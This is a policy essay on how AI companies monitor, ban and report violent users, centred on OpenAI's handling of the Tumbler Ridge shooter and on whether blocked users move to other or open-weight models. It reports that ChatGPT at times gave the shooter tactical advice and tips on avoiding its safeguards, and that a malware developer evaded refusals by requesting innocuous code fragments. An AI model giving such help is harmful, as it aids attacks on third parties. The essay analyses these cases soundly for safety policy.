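Some careful attackers will probably leave a service once they know that it monitors them, and the company won't catch them. But careless attackers seem to be common. The lone actors that Schuurman and colleagues studied were mostly bad at secrecy, although they had good reason to expect police attention. The Florida analyst described a murder to ChatGPT months after OpenAI had said publicly that it might report such users.

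Keeping the monitoring secret is not a realistic alternative. If it leads to arrests, the details will come out in court or in the press. Secrecy would also deceive millions of users about who might read their messages.

Even if monitoring could be kept secret, the secrecy might add little. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 planners are careless and 20 are careful. Secret monitoring finds 65 of the careless planners but only five of the careful ones, because they disguise their requests. Announcing the monitoring drives away all 20 careful planners, so it loses five of the 70 detections. But if each careful planner would kill ten times as many people as a careless one, those five account for over 40% of the harm that secret monitoring could have prevented. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker for school shootings than for attacks that need patience and skill, where careful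 planners probably matter most.

Monitoring may do more damage by silencing people who would never attack anyone. The people it looks for often need help themselves. Nearly half of the shooters Silver and colleagues studied had thought about suicide or shown suicidal behaviour before the attack, and over half of the attackers the Secret Service studied had symptoms of mental illness. Many harmless people share these problems. Someone who writes "I want to kill my father" may mean that home has become unbearable, and might stop writing if the police could read it.

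Monitoring could discourage many people from talking about a desire to hurt others, even if it affected only a small share of them. In Clemmow and colleagues' survey, 12.8% of respondents had expressed such a desire at some time. The same share of a billion users would be 128 million people. If monitoring discouraged just 1% of them from talking about it, that would be 1.28 million people, compared with the 81 planners found in the earlier example.

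How much harm this would do depends on whether talking to a chatbot helps them. ChatGPT encouraged the Florida State University suspect to seek counselling, apparently without success, but other users may have taken similar advice. Some people who stopped confiding in a chatbot might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which could be better for them, but others would talk to nobody.

OpenAI could look for this effect in its own data by checking whether, after a widely reported arrest, users in the country concerned wrote less often about violent or suicidal thoughts while users elsewhere did not. A drop would give a rough idea of how many people had stopped confiding in ChatGPT. It would not prove that they had lost a source of help, since some might have found help elsewhere.

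Companies can also reduce the fear by explaining what they do not report. OpenAI says it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, and directs people at risk of harming themselves to crisis services. A frightened user may not know which group they belong to. A short message could explain that having violent thoughts, or asking for help with them, is not enough to trigger a police report. This would tell attackers very little, and it might encourage a teenager who is scared of their own thoughts to keep talking.

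## What should a company do with a user it has flagged?

Finding a dangerous user does not by itself prevent harm. OpenAI found the account of a future school shooter eight months before her attack and closed it, but did not tell the police. Dozens of lawsuits now depend on whether closing the account was enough.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured.

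OpenAI has admitted most of what happened to her first account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

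Accounts differ on how hard OpenAI's staff pushed for a referral. Mother Jones (2026) reported that employees debated it and company leaders decided the case fell below the threshold. According to Claims Journal (2026), the people suing OpenAI allege that a safety team recommended sending the chats to the police, that leaders vetoed this, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. The plaintiffs are seeking OpenAI's internal documents, which should show whether leaders overruled a formal recommendation or settled a disagreement among staff.

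Most of what the public knows about the second account comes from a September 2026 Mother Jones article by Mark Follman. He reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoke to several people who knew about the matter, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that Follman's article does not disclose its sources.

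Follman describes long fantasies about mass killing and talk of notoriety, guns and explosives. He reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage but at other times gave her advice on tactics and even on avoiding its safeguards. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. It needs to explain what its staff did about any flag, or improve its detection if there was none.

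Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits in California, and students and teachers filed another 30 in September, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). One family alleges that ChatGPT deepened the shooter's fixation on violence. It also argues that the ban was largely ineffective because an OpenAI help page explained how people with deactivated accounts could register again. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the newer plaintiffs accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety. British Columbia's government has also sued.

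OpenAI disputes that it is legally responsible. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses are and where the courts can judge the roles of the local police, schools and mental health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). In December it told the courts that it had no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*).

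OpenAI cites those figures in ChatGPT's defence, but they also show that the user carried on despite 1,800 refusals, which would be about five a day over a year of daily use. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, and it is unclear how many came from each account. Still, counting refusals per user might have brought her back to a reviewer's attention. A judge has rejected OpenAI's request to keep all her conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so outsiders may soon be able to check both sides' descriptions.

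### Would a phone call have prevented it?

British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The claim is reasonable if it means only that a call might have worked. The police would have had to identify the user, take violent chats seriously even though they contained no stated plan, and find something they could act on. They would also have had to keep paying attention for eight months, or do something in June that still mattered in February.

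Suppose the police had an 80% chance of identifying her, a 50% chance of following up properly if they did, and a 50% chance of preventing the attack if they followed up. The call would then have had a 20% chance of working, which would have been well worth it with eight lives at stake. But OpenAI did not know in June that she would attack anyone, and it presumably had other users who had written similar things, so it faced the harder problem of choosing a rule for all of them.

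### How each response affects a determined attacker

A company can combine several responses and vary them between flagged users. The next table compares how each one affects an attacker who will not be discouraged.

| Response | Effect on the attacker | What the company can still see | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | Takes away one tool, perhaps briefly | Nothing, unless it recognises a new account | Staff treat the case as closed |
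| Restrict or pause it | Withholds the most useful help | Most later activity, if the person stays | The person notices and leaves |
| Keep watching | None directly | All later activity on the account | Nobody reads the decisive message in time |
| Offer help | Little, unless the person is still undecided | All later activity on the account | Staff mistake an offer for an intervention |
| Alert a parent or friend | Brings in someone who can see the person | All later activity, if the person stays | The contact is a target, or does nothing |
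| Refer to the police | Can stop the person by force | Depends on what else the company does | Police harm someone who was never dangerous |

A ban works reasonably well against a fraudster, who may need a stable account to make money. But it only inconveniences a would-be killer, and the company loses its best source of information about them. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that attackers often get past technology companies' restrictions and continue to refine their plans. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user. In those cases, the company doesn't tell anyone who knows the user that there was a reason to worry.

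A ban may also give the user a new grievance. We can only guess whether losing an account has ever pushed anyone towards violence, but the loss could matter to someone who treats a chatbot as their only friend, as Jaswant Singh Chail treated Sarai. A company that bans such a person should at least tell them how to appeal and where to find help.

Restricting an account avoids some of the problems with a ban. The company could block questions about weapons, buildings and past attacks while still letting the person talk about school, work or loneliness. Reviewers could still see the account and whether the person was getting better or worse. But somebody has to check it, and leaving an account open "for monitoring" without setting a date for the next review would be worse than a ban, because the chatbot would go on helping the person.

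Offering help takes little effort, and an undecided user might accept it. But the 500 recommendations in the Tumbler Ridge case suggest that repeating the same automated advice has limits. If someone ignores it the first 50 times, the next 450 are unlikely to change much, so a company could treat repeated failure as a reason to involve a person.

A friend or relative can knock on a bedroom door or lock up a gun, which a company cannot do. OpenAI can notify parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April it announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults name someone to be notified if they may need support. A determined attacker is unlikely to name one, so the feature will mostly reach people who want help or who set it up before things went wrong.

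Alerting the family can also be dangerous. Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and brother. Nobody knows whether a warning would have saved them or put them at greater risk, but a company should not automatically alert a family about violence without first considering whether a relative might be the target.

Only the responses in the last two rows of the table involve people who can act outside the chat. That makes these responses very important against someone who ignores warnings and can get around a ban, but it also makes mistakes with them the most damaging.

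### Threat assessment

Short of arresting someone, the police can work with a threat assessment team, which might also include a psychologist and a teacher. The team asks what the person is angry about, whether they have begun to plan an attack, whether they can get a weapon, and what has recently gone wrong in their life.

The team then manages the case, often for months. It might arrange treatment, settle a dispute at work, persuade relatives to remove guns from the house, or ask the police to intervene. Much of this can help with someone who does not fear punishment, because it takes away their weapons or may ease the grievance that makes them want to attack.

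An AI company can give a local assessment team evidence that the team would otherwise never see, but it cannot do the team's job. The company should decide whether a case deserves a proper assessment, and local professionals should carry it out. This works only where a local team exists.

The best-known trial of threat assessment took place in schools. In *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* (2012), Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 schools either to use a structured assessment or to handle threats as usual, and followed 201 students who had made threats. Students in the assessment schools were more likely to receive counselling and a meeting with their parents, and less likely to be suspended for a long time or transferred to another school. The process therefore seems to make the response to threats less punitive.

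The trial could not show whether threat assessment prevents killings, because killings are far too rare among students who make threats. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who come to a team's attention would otherwise attack, and that assessment halves that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Practitioners rely instead on individual cases. Some told Mother Jones about cases in which a chatbot had accelerated someone's violent planning and a team reached the person before they hurt anyone. These accounts are encouraging, but nobody can know how many of those people would have attacked.

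### How certain should a company be before it calls the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was a "credible and imminent" risk of serious harm. Requiring the risk to be credible protects novelists, people who are venting and people making dark jokes. The word "imminent" limits referrals to attacks that are about to happen, which makes sense for an emergency call but is poorly suited to the many attackers who plan weeks ahead. In the FBI study, two-thirds of the active shooters whose planning time was known had planned for at least a month. If a company waits until the danger is imminent, the police get better evidence but have much less time to act.

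A lower threshold would catch more attackers and more innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's reviewers have found 80 users who will attack unless stopped, mixed in with thousands of harmless ones, and that the police prevent 30% of the attacks the company reports to them.

| Threshold | Future attackers referred | Innocent people referred | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
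| Credible and imminent | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Credible | 70 | 1,000 | 21 |

The lower threshold prevents 12 more attacks and sends the police to 990 more innocent people, or about 83 for each extra attack prevented. Dividing all 1,000 innocent people by all 21 attacks gives only 48, but that average understates the harm of lowering the threshold because it includes the easiest cases, which the higher threshold already catches. If the lower threshold sent the police to 10,000 innocent people instead of 1,000, the figure would be more than 800 for each extra attack prevented.

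Whether 83 is acceptable depends on what happens to those people. Many people would probably accept a trained officer having a short, polite conversation with each of them to prevent a school shooting. Far fewer would accept armed police breaking down their doors, or a court holding them for weeks. The best threshold is therefore lower for a town with a good threat assessment team than for one that can only send an armed patrol.

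A company could also use two thresholds. It would make an emergency call when violence seems imminent, and send less urgent cases to a threat assessment unit with a clear statement of what it does and does not know. This approach would have suited the Tumbler Ridge case, where the company had eight months to act and there was apparently no stated date for an attack. It requires a unit that is willing to accept such reports and has enough staff to read them.

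### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI worked with experts to loosen its referral criteria, so a user no longer has to state the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer Van Rootselaar's first account under the new rules. She did not say how many other banned accounts would qualify, so readers can't judge how far the threshold has moved.

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February. If the new criteria were already in use before the shooting, OpenAI might have found Van Rootselaar in time by rereading accounts it had banned under the old ones. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, similarly wanted OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*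 (Osman, 2026). Any company that loosens its criteria should routinely do such a review, starting with the most serious cases.

OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review how sensitive its automated filters are. These measures may matter as much as a new threshold. For example, a correct decision to refer a user achieves little if the report takes an extra week to reach the right police officers.

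OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every five million users if ChatGPT has about a billion users. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but, as Rijo points out, it gave no baseline and did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how many concerned threats against particular people. To support its claim, OpenAI cited news reports about two cases, which do not show how many plots the referrals disrupted.

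OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, with another every six months. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but has not committed to particular figures. Arrests would be an incomplete measure, since the police may arrest someone harmless, and a good intervention may end in treatment instead of arrest. The report would be more useful if OpenAI followed a sample of referrals for a year and recorded what the police found, what they did, and whether they later concluded that the person had been dangerous.

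In October OpenAI announced further changes to ChatGPT itself, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, and it will avoid comparing in detail how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask about victims, communities and warning signs. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when their questions look harmless.

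A determined attacker can find most of this history elsewhere, so the new limits will deny them little information. The limits may do more to stop ChatGPT from acting as an interested companion that discusses mass killings at any hour and compares victim counts on request. Both the Florida State University suspect and Van Rootselaar asked about earlier shootings shortly before the attacks. The limits also affect students, journalists and researchers, who can no longer get these details from ChatGPT by explaining why they want them.

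ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. After a pause, unlike a permanent ban, the person might return to the same account, so the company may still be able to monitor them. But ending a chat could cut off a frightened person who was about to accept help. A pause would be a good time for a human to review the account, since repeated endings are a stronger warning sign than any single message.

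Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their child's account over violence. The company is also working on alerts for account pauses. The alerts fix one weakness of a silent ban for teenagers with linked accounts, but parents who get one will need advice on what to do next.

### Should the law require companies to report?

The families' legal argument draws on a 1976 ruling by California's supreme court that therapists have a duty to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. In that case, a man told his psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her in 1969. Most American states later adopted some version of the therapists' duty.

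One family argues that ChatGPT in effect practised therapy without a licence, and that this gave OpenAI a similar duty. OpenAI replies that it does not have the "special duty" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". The comparison has some force, because people tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell a therapist. But a therapist has met the patient and has perhaps a few dozen others. The Tarasoff ruling also concerned a threat to one particular woman, whereas Mother Jones reported that Van Rootselaar's first account contained scenarios about attacking a shopping mall.

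The Tarasoff case also shows the risk of relying on the police alone, because the psychologist called them and his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national standards for when AI companies must contact the police, and Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the federal government would step in if OpenAI did not change. In September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to give prosecutors a clearer way to hold AI companies and their staff accountable. Unlike a duty to report, a criminal penalty for recklessness could punish a company for what its chatbot told an attacker, even if nobody at the company had seen the conversation.

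American states have so far regulated chatbots more closely over suicide than over violence. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as directing them to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they made such referrals. The law does not require them to report violent users to the police, but its annual count is a useful model. Lawmakers could require a similar count of police referrals without telling companies whom to refer.

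American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. Possessing an abusive image is itself a crime, and software can often match the image to a known one. Reporting threats of violence is a different task, because a violent message is usually legal and its meaning depends on who wrote it and why.

### What wider reporting would cost

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes a lower legal threshold for reporting users to the police on civil-liberties grounds. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban. But he argues that a lower threshold would push companies to watch their users more closely and expose innocent people to police investigations "or worse". It would also be hard to limit the change to chatbots, because companies also handle emails, text messages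 and stored documents. A rule for "AI conversations" could therefore become a rule for nearly everything people write.

Many people use chatbots to keep a diary, draft letters or say things they would never say aloud. If the law required companies to search these private conversations for signs of danger and report the worst to the police, the state would gain a form of surveillance that it might never be allowed to run itself.

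A duty to report would also distort companies' incentives. A company that misses an attacker may face dozens of lawsuits and a government inquiry, but it will usually face no consequences for wrongly reporting a lonely teenager. If lawmakers punish only missed attackers, companies will protect themselves by reporting almost anyone, and the police will have less time for each report. A fair law would penalise companies for careless reports as well as for carelessly failing to report.

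People reported by mistake may suffer serious harm. Rijo describes the case of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer, one of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as evidence of success. Police accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

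He may have been dangerous, and a child's life may have depended on the report. But 54 days is a long time to hold someone before a court has decided the case. A message can also look very different without the chatbot reply that prompted it. If a user writes "yes, exactly like that", the police need to know what the chatbot had just suggested. A company that refers a user to the police should send enough of both sides of the exchange for them to understand it.

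In this case, an American company also had no control over what officials in another country did after it reported a man there to American police. In a country where the police torture suspects or jail people for their politics, a mistaken report could do far more harm than the average threat that a report prevents. A company that operates worldwide therefore needs to consider who will receive a report, even if it uses the same definition of danger everywhere.

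Some evidence suggests that duties to warn can backfire. Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states as they adopted different versions of the Tarasoff rule, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. Potentially violent patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. States that adopted a mandatory duty may have differed in other ways, so the estimate warrants the same caution as the studies of gun waiting periods, but it suggests that lawmakers should not assume that more warnings will reduce deaths.

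A company should still report a credible plan to kill. The objections apply mainly to vague threats and mandatory reporting, and they weaken as the evidence gets stronger. Geist himself wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of disclosures they make to the police each year. If those standards prove too strict, he wants the government to set uniform ones that better balance safety and privacy.

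Published totals would not help someone a company had wrongly reported. OpenAI allows users to appeal a ban, but it describes no appeal against a referral, and people can hardly contest a report they don't know about. Once the police had closed a case without finding a threat, the company could tell the person what it had sent and ask the police to correct their records. That would be too late to prevent a frightening visit, but it might keep messages from one bad night from affecting the person for years.

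## Do blocked users simply go elsewhere?

Refusals, bans and identity checks cover only the service of the company that runs them. A user blocked by one chatbot can try another within seconds or find many of the same answers with a search engine. Someone with a little technical skill can download an open-weight model and use it with no reviewer reading the chats and no account to ban. If attackers who don't mind effort will always find a substitute, one company's safeguards change where people plan attacks but not how many they carry out, and honest users still have to put up with the refusals.

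The best evidence for this objection comes from hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's powerful hacking abilities from malicious people, and agrees with them. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

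One company's safeguards are useless only if nearly all blocked users go elsewhere and lose nothing by moving. Criminologists call this kind of move displacement, and they have spent decades looking for it.

### Displacement in ordinary crime

Guerette and Bowers (2009) is the best-known review of displacement after situational crime prevention. It started with more than 200 evaluations, 102 of which had looked for displacement or its opposite, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Those 102 contained 574 observations, such as a check on whether burglaries rose in the next street. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or ways that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a "diffusion of benefits". This may happen because offenders don't know exactly where a measure ends. When displacement did occur,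 it was on average smaller than the original drop in crime.

The 26% is the share of observations that two reviewers judged consistent with displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, and the Center recommends using the figures as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement. For example, an evaluator who counts burglaries in neighbouring streets will not detect a burglar who has taken up online fraud.

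Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that displacement was far from inevitable when police concentrated on small areas, and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit. Such studies would miss offenders who moved to the other side of town, so *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* examined 43 studies of measures that covered larger areas. Displacement was not common there either.

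Most of this research concerns ordinary crimes such as burglary and car theft. Many burglars and car thieves act when they see an easy chance, and may do nothing if it disappears. Someone who has spent six months planning to attack a particular school is less likely to give up. Changing chatbots is also much easier than getting to know a new neighbourhood. Both differences suggest displacement will be more common among determined misusers of AI than among burglars.

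### Terrorists who changed methods

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for displacement among people with stronger motives. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by method, and estimated the effects of six policies. In simplified form, their type of model is

yₜ = c + A·yₜ₋₁ + b·Pₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ lists the number of attacks of each kind in quarter t, and c is a list of constants. A describes how the number of attacks of each kind is related to the previous quarter's numbers for every kind. Pₜ is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards, so b is the policy's immediate effect on each kind of attack, and eₜ is the variation the model doesn't explain. Unlike a model of hijackings alone, this model can show whether kidnappings rose when hijackings fell.

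Airport metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations, according to *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders estimated terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other complicated operations such as kidnappings. In a US National Science Foundation article, Sandler adds that terrorists who attacked people instead of facilities may have carried out fewer attacks but done more harm. If so, counting attacks would overstate how well the security measures worked.

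One-for-one switching is far more than in the British gas study, where, by a rough estimate, only one person in nine changed methods. A likely reason is that kidnapping, like hijacking, gives a terrorist group hostages, publicity and something to bargain with, whereas many suicidal people apparently found the alternatives to gas unacceptable.

The estimate should not be generalised to all terrorists. Kidnappings may have risen after 1973 partly for reasons unrelated to airports, and the study of the West Bank barrier found little displacement. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism and says only that metal detectors "may" have displaced attacks. Still, the contrast between gas and hijackings suggests asking how well the substitute for a blocked AI system does what the attacker needs.

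### How far behind are open-weight models?

A rival chatbot is the closest substitute for most people, but open-weight models matter more for this objection because no company can withdraw them. Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, by finding when a closed model first reached the same score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag using an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

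The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October, Barry compared models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on long attacks that they had to carry out unaided in simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The longer lag comes from the simulated networks, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats that result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

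| Source | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 (China) | Almost 7 months |

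AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap in hacking was narrowing. Switching models can also save the attacker money. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

These lags apply to people who can run the largest open-weight models, usually on rented computers. A company that rents out computers could in principle notice misuse, so an especially cautious attacker might want a model that runs at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. An attacker who wants complete privacy may therefore have to use a model that is several more months behind.

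### What a few months are worth

If blocked attackers have to wait six months for a similar model, the delay can prevent hacking attacks permanently, because defenders can use the time to fix the weaknesses that the new model finds. A weakness that takes four months to fix will be gone before the attackers get a similar model, but one that takes nine months will leave them three months to exploit it.

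Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026 by giving its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. According to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has comparable hacking abilities. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they have an interest in presenting the restriction as a success, and defenders may not have fixed every vulnerability they found. But even if they had fixed only half, attackers with GLM-5.3 would have had at least 5,000 fewer weaknesses to exploit.

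Developers of the Firefox web browser publish the code for some fixes before users receive the update, which can reveal the weaknesses to attackers. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start for defenders is therefore much less useful if updates reach users slowly.

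Someone planning a shooting loses almost nothing they need by moving from the best chatbot to a much weaker one. A model from two years ago can explain how to operate a gun, and keeping a student union's opening hours secret for six months would not make it harder to attack later. Safeguards against such attackers therefore have to stop the person or reveal the plan.

### Attackers who use several models

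Some attackers already divide their work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malicious software, then asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they did so. Stop News, a Russian propaganda operation, used ChatGPT to write video scripts and instructions that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

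These attackers may have used other tools for reasons unrelated to refusals. Stop News seems to have used them because it wanted videos, as a legitimate advertising agency might. But dividing the work can also hide its purpose. When ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably assembled them elsewhere.

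Some blocked users return to the same service. OpenAI shut down Stop News's accounts in 2024, but the operation came back to ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge attacker also returned to ChatGPT after her ban, although she could have chosen a rival. People may prefer a tool they know, and companies can take advantage of this by watching for returning users. It is unclear how often blocked users return, because OpenAI can see those who come back but not those who have left for good. Its threat reports also mostly concern criminal gangs, propaganda firms and government-linked hackers, who may have more time and skill for using several models than a lone attacker does.

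### How much is a safeguard worth if people move?

A company can still prevent harm if most blocked users move. Some may stop, and those who move may get worse help or run a greater risk of being caught. Let s be the share of blocked users who stop. Let p₀ be the chance that an attack would work with the original chatbot's help, and p₁ the chance with the substitute's help. Let d₀ be the chance that someone catches a user who stays, and d₁ the chance for a user who moves. The share of successful attacks that the safeguard prevents is then

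V = 1 − (1 − s) · p₁(1 − d₁) / [p₀(1 − d₀)]

For example, suppose 100 people want help with a hacking attack. If an AI company helped them, each attack would have a 50% chance of working and a 20% chance that the attacker was caught before it succeeded, so 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 attacks would succeed. If the company blocks all 100, suppose 20 give up and 80 move to an open-weight model, which gives them only a 25% chance. Their chance of being caught also falls to 10%, because no AI company is watching them. That leaves 80 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 18 successful attacks, so the safeguard prevents 22 of the original 40, or 55%, even though 80 of the 100 people went elsewhere.

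The next table compares these hackers with 100 people planning shootings. None of the planners stop, and any chatbot is good enough for them. If they stay, the first company has a 30% chance of getting each of them caught, but this falls to 20% if they leave early, because the company sees less of what they write. All these numbers are invented.

| Who moves, and where | Chance that the attack works | Chance of being caught | Successes without the block | Successes with it | Share prevented |
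|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers, to an open-weight model | 50% → 25% | 20% → 10% | 40 | 18 | 55% |
| Shooters, to an open-weight model | 50% → 50% | 30% → 20% | 35 | 40 | −14% |
| Shooters, to another monitored chatbot | 50% → 50% | 30% → 44% | 35 | 28 | 20% |

Blocking the shooters makes things worse if they move to a model on their own computers, because they lose nothing by switching and are now hidden. In that case, at least 13 of the 100 would have to stop before the block did any good. If they move to another chatbot whose company also has a 30% chance of getting them caught, the block helps, because two companies have had a chance to notice them and the combined chance of getting them caught is 44% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). The risk of losing sight of them is a reason to refuse a dangerous question without closing the account, at least while somebody is reviewing it.

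People who stop are probably less determined than those who move elsewhere, and perhaps less capable. The formula counts both groups as equally dangerous, so it may overstate the safeguard's benefit.

The hardest number to find is s, since a company can see that a user has left but not where they went. Two companies could estimate part of it together by converting their users' email addresses into scrambled codes and having an independent researcher count how many people turned up at the second company within a day of being refused by the first. Comparing that count with the count for similar users who had not been refused would show how many moved because of the refusal. The result would be only a minimum, because it would miss anyone who used a different address or an open-weight model.

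### Common minimum standards

An attacker would gain much less by switching chatbots if all of them met the same minimum standard. At present they differ widely. In the test of ten chatbots with users who hinted at violence, Claude refused most requests for practical help and Perplexity refused none.

A standard that most companies follow does little against a patient attacker. Suppose that nine of ten chatbots always refuse a request and the tenth always answers. Someone who tries them in random order will get 4.5 refusals on average before an answer, which might take ten minutes. That delay could matter if the person is about to start shooting, and an undecided user might give up after the second refusal. A patient attacker will keep trying chatbots until one answers, so the standard can't stop them until every company follows it. But each refusal does give another company a chance to notice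 what the person wants.

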